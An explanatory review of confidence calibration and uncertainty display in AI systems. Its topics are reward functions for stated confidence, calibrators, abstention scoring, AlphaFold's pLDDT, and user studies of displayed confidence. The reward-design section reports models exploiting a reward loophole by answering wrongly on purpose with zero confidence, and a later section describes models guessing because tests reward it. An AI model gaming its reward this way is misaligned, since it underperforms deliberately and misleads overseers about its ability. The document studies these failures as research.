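Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this training can also concentrate a model's probability on a single output, which makes token probabilities less useful as a sign of uncertainty.

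Damani and colleagues had the model state a probability q of being right after each answer, and changed the reward to

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The table compares other statements and shows what would happen with the plain absolute error.

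| Stated probability | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The average squared error is lowest when the model's stated confidence is the true probability, 0.7. The average absolute error is lowest at 1, so training on it would lead the model to exaggerate its confidence. In general, if p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest only when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

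The average reward is then p² − (q − p)². A model that states its true probability of being right (q = p) receives p² on average, which is 0.49 for a 70% chance of being right and 0.81 for a 90% chance. It can therefore still increase its reward by finding better answers.

Without the first term of the reward, a model could score higher by giving wrong answers. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% confidence would receive −0.21 on average, while one that always answers wrongly and states 0 would receive 0. The hint method has a similar loophole, so DeVries and Taylor penalize low confidence.

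*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do exploit this loophole. Training a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on the squared error alone reduced its accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets.

Keeping the correctness reward but doubling the weight of the squared error can also lower accuracy. An honest answer then earns an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative if p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so it scores better on hard questions. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly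 changed on another, so models do not always learn to fail deliberately. With a weight of 1 or less, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, a deliberately wrong answer never earns more on average than an honest one.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

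| Confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated, correctness reward only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second language model as judge | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, squared-error term added | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward greatly improved stated confidence, with only slightly lower accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Its advantage in ranking was largest on the other datasets. But an ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model sometimes gave incompatible answers probabilities that summed to more than 1.

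For models trained on mathematics, the judge ranked answers better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), and both had an ECE of 0.10. First training the models briefly on written examples of uncertainty analysis raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

On HotpotQA, the new reward improved calibration much more than the analysis of its own uncertainty that the model writes before giving a confidence score. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

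Other researchers vary what the model states. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks the model whether it knows the answer and accepts only "Yes" or "No". These responses are easy to read but do not distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

Stated confidence looks less like a confidence branch than P(IK) does, because it has no extra output layer. It also relies on correctness labels, since the reward depends on whether each answer is right.

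### Separate calibrators and selectors

A developer can also leave the model alone and fit a separate function that combines several signals. With two signals, such as token probability and stated confidence, Platt scaling becomes

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + b)))

where s₁ and s₂ are the signals converted to logits, and the fit chooses a₁, a₂ and b on held-out answers with correctness labels. Suppose it gives 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8. An answer with 0.9 on both signals gets a probability of 0.83. If the stated confidence is only 0.5, the result is 0.63. With one signal, these two answers would have tied. A second signal can therefore improve the ranking, provided that it adds information about correctness. This resembles recalibrating c after training more than it resembles the confidence branch itself.

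Terven and colleagues compared calibrating a model's existing confidence score with training the model more extensively, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. For the baseline, they fitted Platt scaling to the model's P(True) score on 500 questions from TriviaQA. They also trained a selector, a version of the model with a small set of added weights, on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled right or wrong, then calibrated it on the same 500 questions. Both methods judged the same answers.

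The scoring depends on a threshold τ. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above τ. The table averages utility (the mean score) and coverage over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. NQ-Open is a version of Natural Questions, and neither the selector nor the calibration used any of its questions.

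| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: utility | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Best reinforcement learning set-up | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
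| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors. At the stricter threshold, calibrated P(True) released 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector released about 21% of them with an error rate of 11.3%. The selector was trained on many more labels, but these alone do not explain its success, because fitting a logistic function of P(True) to the same 8,000 labels brought no improvement. The selector must therefore have learned to use information that P(True) lacks.

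On NQ-Open, always abstaining would have scored higher than any of these methods. The selector's ranking transferred fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648 for P(True), but its probabilities were too high. At the 0.65 threshold, 45.7% of the released answers were wrong, compared with at most 35% if the probabilities had been calibrated. At the 0.85 threshold, 33.8% were wrong, compared with at most 15%.

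Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. Correcting the labels of the reviewed answers, which were only a small part of the test, raised the selector's utility on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004. Refitting the calibrator on some labelled NQ-Open questions might also help. Terven and colleagues did not try this, but they cite earlier work in which a calibrator benefited from examples outside its main subject.

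They also trained the model itself to answer or abstain, using the same scoring rule as the reward. The results varied so much between runs that none of the changes they tested clearly helped. This is difficult partly because training compares each sampled response with the others for the same question. If all the samples are answers, a higher τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison does not change. The model learns about the penalty for answering only when some samples are abstentions.

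### Calibration without correctness labels

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrated confidence against agreement instead of correctness. They asked the model each calibration question twice and recorded whether the second answer meant the same as the first. A single match is weak evidence, but the match rate over many questions is informative. If 200 first answers have similar token probabilities and the second answer agrees with 140 of them, the calibrated confidence for such answers is 0.7. Isotonic regression does this for the whole range of scores.

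In a second version, the researchers train a logistic regression to predict agreement from the model's internal activations, then recalibrate its output in the same way. After fitting, both versions need only one answer per question. The table averages results over 36 combinations of models and datasets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
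| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence, without special training | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities recalibrated on agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Activations trained on agreement | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Activations trained on correctness | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Agreement gave most of the improvement in calibration that correctness labels would have given. Asking for 100 more answers gave by far the best ranking, but would take too much computation for many uses.

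DeVries and Taylor's method also avoids marking predictions right or wrong, but it needs the correct answers to make its hints, whereas Zollo and colleagues' method does not need them. However, their score measures how consistent a model's answers are. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its agreement is as high as if that answer were right. This may be why the version trained on activations had an ECE of 0.119 on science and general-knowledge questions, compared with 0.046 on mathematics.

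Zollo and colleagues also calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. Across science and general-knowledge datasets, the version trained on activations had an ECE of 0.157, compared with 0.290 for raw token probabilities. Recalibrated token probabilities transferred less reliably. They were the best calibrated of the label-free scores when the dataset stayed the same, but between two mathematics datasets their ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities.

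### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A score can predict a model's errors even if the model doesn't use that information when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models do use it. They turned 1,000 factual questions into multiple-choice ones and recorded each model's probability for its chosen option. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

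GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was more likely to abstain when its earlier confidence, after temperature scaling, was low, and it did so more than half the time when that confidence was below about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. The abstentions were not very selective, though, since accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on the answered ones. The prompt included instructions to be cautious and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

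To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations separately for 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations while the model processed new questions reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

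This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer alone. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, so the difference between the groups probably also includes a general tendency to abstain. In their statistical analysis, shifts in probability between the answers and the abstain option accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence accounted for about a quarter.

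Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the token probabilities did, but they still helped to predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore adds information about whether a model will abstain, though not necessarily about whether its answer is right.

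Linear probes on Gemma's activations, taken just before it answered, explained 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% in stated confidence. But when used to predict whether the answer was correct, the activations had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the token probabilities.

The models followed explicit thresholds only loosely. GPT-4o was told to answer if it was more than about 46% confident, but it still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction. A developer who wants a particular threshold would do better to apply it outside the model.

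### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. Developers use such tests to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess.

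*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Only one of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

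If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would in an exam.

A test of the proposal on SimpleQA used four leading models and a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. The method reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so an ordinary test would rate the model as worse. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same method raised its average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

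Most of the method's apparent benefit came from the penalty. Subtracting a point for each error made the method look better for all four models, even when the question did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score when it answered only once, from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered only once, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

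In earlier experiments with three models and two datasets, Terven and colleagues trained some models with 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and others with a penalty for errors. When they scored all the models with penalties, those trained with penalties did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, but only one of their six scores was above zero. The improvement supports the argument, although a model should do well on the scoring rule used to train it. A penalty favors abstaining on questions the model would get wrong, but the model may still be unable to identify those questions.

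Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A test that states a threshold measures how well a model follows a stated rule, so a model could pass it and still guess too much in ordinary use.

The model trained by Damani and colleagues could answer every question and state its uncertainty as a probability, so it became much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Tests that count only right answers discourage abstention, but they neither penalise nor reward a model for giving a calibrated probability with each answer, so developers need another reason to train for calibration.

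Tan and colleagues proved that scoring stated probabilities and penalising errors are closely related. A model that states 0.7 in effect answers in every test with a threshold below 0.7 and abstains in the rest. Averaging the penalised scores over all thresholds, with more weight on the lower ones, gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A test could therefore ask for an answer and a probability, and score both without choosing a threshold.

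## Whether people can read and use the score

DeVries and Taylor support their description of the confidence score c as "intuitively interpretable" in three ways. The score always lies between 0 and 1, a coloured map of c on the XOR data looks sensible, and they chose the budget β so that the best threshold for detecting unfamiliar images is around 0.5. They do not report measuring calibration (they use "calibrate" to mean choosing a threshold) or testing the score with users.

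### What the claim rests on

A fixed range makes a score easy to display, for example as a bar that is full at 1. An uncertainty of 3.7 on an open-ended scale means little to someone who has not seen other values. But a sigmoid maps any number into this range, even one that is useless as a measure of confidence.

The XOR map is better evidence, because a reader can compare c with the data at every point. Nobody can draw such a map for CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 pixel values, so the user of an image classifier sees only the value of c.

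A threshold of 0.5 is easy to remember, and choosing β to produce it hardly affected detection. However, a developer can rescale any score to have a threshold of 0.5. For example, if the best threshold for the maximum softmax probability is 0.9, raising every score to the power of 6.6 moves the threshold to 0.5 and leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

A c of 0.5, the threshold that minimises detection error, is about equally common among familiar and unfamiliar images. If half of all inputs were unfamiliar, an image with this score would therefore have an even chance of being unfamiliar. If only one input in 100 were unfamiliar, the chance would be about 1%. The chance that the label is right depends on the penalty weight λ and can be much higher than 50%, so a user who reads 0.5 as a 50% chance of a correct label may discard a good prediction.

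The paper supports the claim that c is easy to display and to compare with a threshold, but it gives no reason to read c as a probability.

### An order, a probability, a signal or a reason

People can want different things from a confidence score, and c does not serve them equally well.

| What the reader wants | Example | What c offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An order of cases | Which scans should a doctor check first? | A usable ranking, though often worse than the maximum softmax probability |
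| A probability | How likely is this diagnosis to be wrong? | Nothing reliable without recalibration |
| A signal to act | Should the system refer this patient? | A threshold, which has to suit the costs and the mix of inputs |
| A reason for the doubt | Is the scan blurred, or is the disease unknown to the network? | Nothing |

Recalibrating the confidence score c cannot show why an input received that score. Suppose three images all have a c of 0.3. One is a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, one is a kitchen, and one is a training photograph of a frog labeled "truck". It would be sensible to take a sharper picture of the animal, reject the kitchen image and correct the frog's label, but a rule that receives only c must treat all three images the same way.

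An image with a wrong label can also have a high c. If someone mislabels a clear test photograph of a frog, the network may correctly predict "frog" with a c of 0.98, and this will count as a confident mistake.

If a developer uses one threshold to reject both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, as DeVries and Taylor suggest, a user who sees a rejection cannot tell which of the two it was.

Additional numbers, such as the largest logit, can help narrow down why a confidence score is low. With three classes, logits of 10, 10 and 0 give the same class probabilities as logits of 1, 1 and −9, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Two classes are tied in both cases, but the largest logit is 10 in the first and 1 in the second. The lower value may indicate that the image resembles neither of the tied classes much.

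Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not change how confident people feel in their decisions or how much they say they rely on the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants who received such an explanation with others who received no explanation. Both groups rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.78 out of 7 on average. Self-reported reliance was also similar, at 33.4 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50. These ratings don't show whether the explanations led to better decisions.

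### A learned score that biologists read every day

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the 3D shapes of proteins, has a learned confidence output that is much easier to interpret than c. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and AlphaFold gives each one a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. According to *Fold or flop*, the public database of AlphaFold predictions holds more than 200 million structures.

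The score predicts a quantity that researchers can measure, the local distance difference test (LDDT). *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains how to compute it. Researchers take pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure and check how well the prediction preserves the distances between them. The LDDT is the average of the percentages of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If these percentages are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% for a residue, its LDDT is 77.5.

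AlphaFold describes each residue internally with a list of 384 numbers. During training, a separate output learns to use this list to predict the residue's LDDT, measured against the known structure. The measured LDDT serves as a graded label for confidence, so a slightly wrong residue gets a different label from a completely wrong one.

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared the predicted scores with measured ones on 10,215 recent protein chains that they had held out, containing about 2.8 million residues. The best straight line through the results was

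measured score = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

Residues with a pLDDT of 90 have a measured score of about 89 on average, and those with a pLDDT of 70 have about 70. The correlation between pLDDT and the measured score was 0.73, so an individual residue's score can still be far from the average for its pLDDT.

The published guidance divides the scale into four bands, each with a standard colour.

| pLDDT | Band | Colour | Interpretation |
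| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | Very high | Dark blue | Good backbone, and about 80% of side chains correctly oriented |
| 70 to 90 | High | Cyan | Backbone generally correct |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Yellow | Needs careful interpretation |
| Below 50 | Very low | Orange | Possibly a region without a fixed shape |

Even with pLDDT, readers cannot tell from a low score alone why a prediction is uncertain. Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape to predict, and low pLDDT identified these regions with an AUROC of 0.897 in a standard test. But Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues also show a low-scoring region that has a known structure, which AlphaFold predicted mostly incorrectly. An output trained to predict whether an experiment would resolve each residue identified disorder somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.921.

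The score is also local, so two parts of a protein can each have a high pLDDT even when AlphaFold places them wrongly relative to each other. AlphaFold has another score, pTM, for the overall arrangement. On 151 long chains, the correlation between pTM and the measured value was 0.84.

Published guidance does not prevent every misreading. *Structural Comparison and Drug Screening of Spike Proteins of Ten SARS-CoV-2 Variants* calls its predicted structures "highly accurate" because their average pLDDT scores were above 75 and most residues scored above 70. Under the guidance, those values indicate a generally correct backbone, and high accuracy starts at 90. The study also compared one prediction with experimental structures, so pLDDT was not its only evidence.

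LDDT compares a predicted structure with a reference structure without superimposing them. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, which describes an undergraduate biochemistry course, incorrectly presents it as a measure of "plausibility" that needs no reference. A student could conclude that a high pLDDT means a physically plausible shape, when it means high expected agreement with an experimental structure.

Other biologists use pLDDT as a sign of how flexible a region is, although it was not trained to predict this. *Exploring the Structural Diversity and Evolution of the D1 Subunit* cites several studies that found it a good indicator, and *Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* reports that it helps predict flexibility. But a low score can also come from a poor prediction of a rigid region.

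pLDDT is readable mainly because its target is defined in physical distances and can be checked against every new experimental structure. Users can learn from the bands what to expect at each level. A developer could publish similar guidance for c by measuring accuracy within ranges of the score on held-out images, but would have to repeat this for each network because the score's scale changes with λ.

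### What people do with a displayed score

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much a score's ranking quality matters to its users. They showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Participants learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. The researchers gave the groups different AIs and controlled each AI's accuracy and ranking quality.

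The last column of the table comes from their mathematical model, in which a person is right on 55% of questions, is always equally sure, and follows the AI if and only if it is more likely to be right than they are.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
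| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

In the fourth row, the best cut-off leads the person to follow about 96% of the AI's right answers and 7% of its wrong ones. The right answers they follow cover 63.6% of all questions. They answer another 34.2% themselves and get 55% of those right, which adds 18.8 points for a total of about 82%. Real participants came close to this, and in the last row they beat the model, perhaps because they had some sense of when their own answers were good.

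An AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time but had a less informative score. This is the clearest evidence that people can use a confidence number, though the conditions were favourable. People got feedback after each trial, which let them learn what the number meant, and few real scores have an AUROC of 0.99. In the FD-Shifts benchmark, c had an AUROC well below that.

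Calibration also matters when people see the confidence score. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The three groups of participants differed only in the average confidence the AI displayed.

| Average displayed confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
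| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction removed roughly 40% of the benefit. Only about a quarter of the people in the miscalibrated groups noticed the error. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters then noticed the problem, but they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more good advice, so their results did not significantly improve.

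On easy datasets, DeVries and Taylor's c resembles the underconfident AI in the city experiment. That experiment suggests that a developer should recalibrate c before showing it to people, because warning them that the scores are too low may not help. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same predictions with raw c, recalibrated c or the maximum softmax probability, and comparing how many correct decisions people make with each score.

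Even perfect calibration is not always enough for people to use a confidence score well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied 703 people playing a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess.

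An AI that gives a 50% chance of red for two piles of cards, one 60% red and the other 40% red, is perfectly calibrated over both piles together. But if the game shows the player mostly black cards from the redder pile and mostly red cards from the other, the player gets a misleading impression of both, and the AI's 50% doesn't correct it. One group played with cards biased in this way. Players in the other groups, whose impressions fitted the AI's score better, were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct a poor first guess. Adjusting the AI's scores to account for players' own confidence improved results by only about two points.

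A displayed score can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 tasks, first alone, then with an AI and then alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence in the second round and stayed closer to it in the third. This shift makes it harder to decide whether to trust the person or the AI by comparing their confidence, because the two are no longer independent. Immediate feedback on correct answers weakened the effect.

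### When showing confidence does not help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no significant benefit from adding probabilities to an AI's answers. In one study, people solved ten visual puzzles with help from an AI that solved six of the ten correctly. People who saw its probability for each option as well as its answers scored 60.5%, about the same as those who saw only its answers. In another study, which used law school admission test questions, people scored 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% with only the answers. Each condition had only 20 people, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit.

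People who saw probabilities on the puzzles gave their display higher ratings for clarity than people who saw explanations gave theirs. A score can therefore seem intuitive without helping people make better decisions, so ease of reading is not proof of interpretability.

The puzzle probabilities did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. They did this afterwards using the same participants' answers, so a new test might give a lower figure. The result still suggests that a score can sometimes help more when an automatic rule uses it than when people are shown it.

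On the law questions, a written explanation from the language model helped much more than probabilities did, raising accuracy to 72.5%. People may be able to check an explanation step by step, which they can't do with a probability.

Other studies report more positive effects of displaying confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who saw the AI's confidence followed it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that showing low confidence made users of a breast cancer system trust it less, agree with it less, and take longer to make their diagnoses. This caution helps only if the advice given low scores is mainly wrong.

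### What language models know and what users think they know

Most users of language models see no confidence number and have to judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information this loses. Across their experiments, 301 people read models' explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores computed from the models' token probabilities.

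| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's own score | AUROC of people's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also overestimated how reliable the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence changed accordingly. To simulate a model that chooses its wording to match its score, the researchers kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

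Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert, which participants in this experiment could not do.

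These models are old by now, but a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, although they are underconfident on the easiest ones.

Adding expressions of doubt helps only if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed recorded exchanges to 210 people. In each exchange, a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Most participants could not see the board and had to judge from the AI's message whether to accept its choice. Only 36% of the AI's choices were correct.

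| What the message contained | Correct choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original words | 79% | 78% |
| Also a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, and doubt added to known mistakes | 74% | 36% |
| Description, and doubt added when the AI's own score was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

The third row shows an ideal case, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add doubt. A real system would have to use its own score, as in the last row. On the choices in this study, that score had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. Of the 42 choices it flagged, 13 were correct. People accepted those 13 choices 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the message described the piece without expressing doubt.

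Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed doubt can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weak, since the differences between the last row and the description alone were mostly not significant. But participants clearly understood the expressions of doubt and rated the AI as much less confident when it used them, and they had no way to know that its doubts were uninformative.
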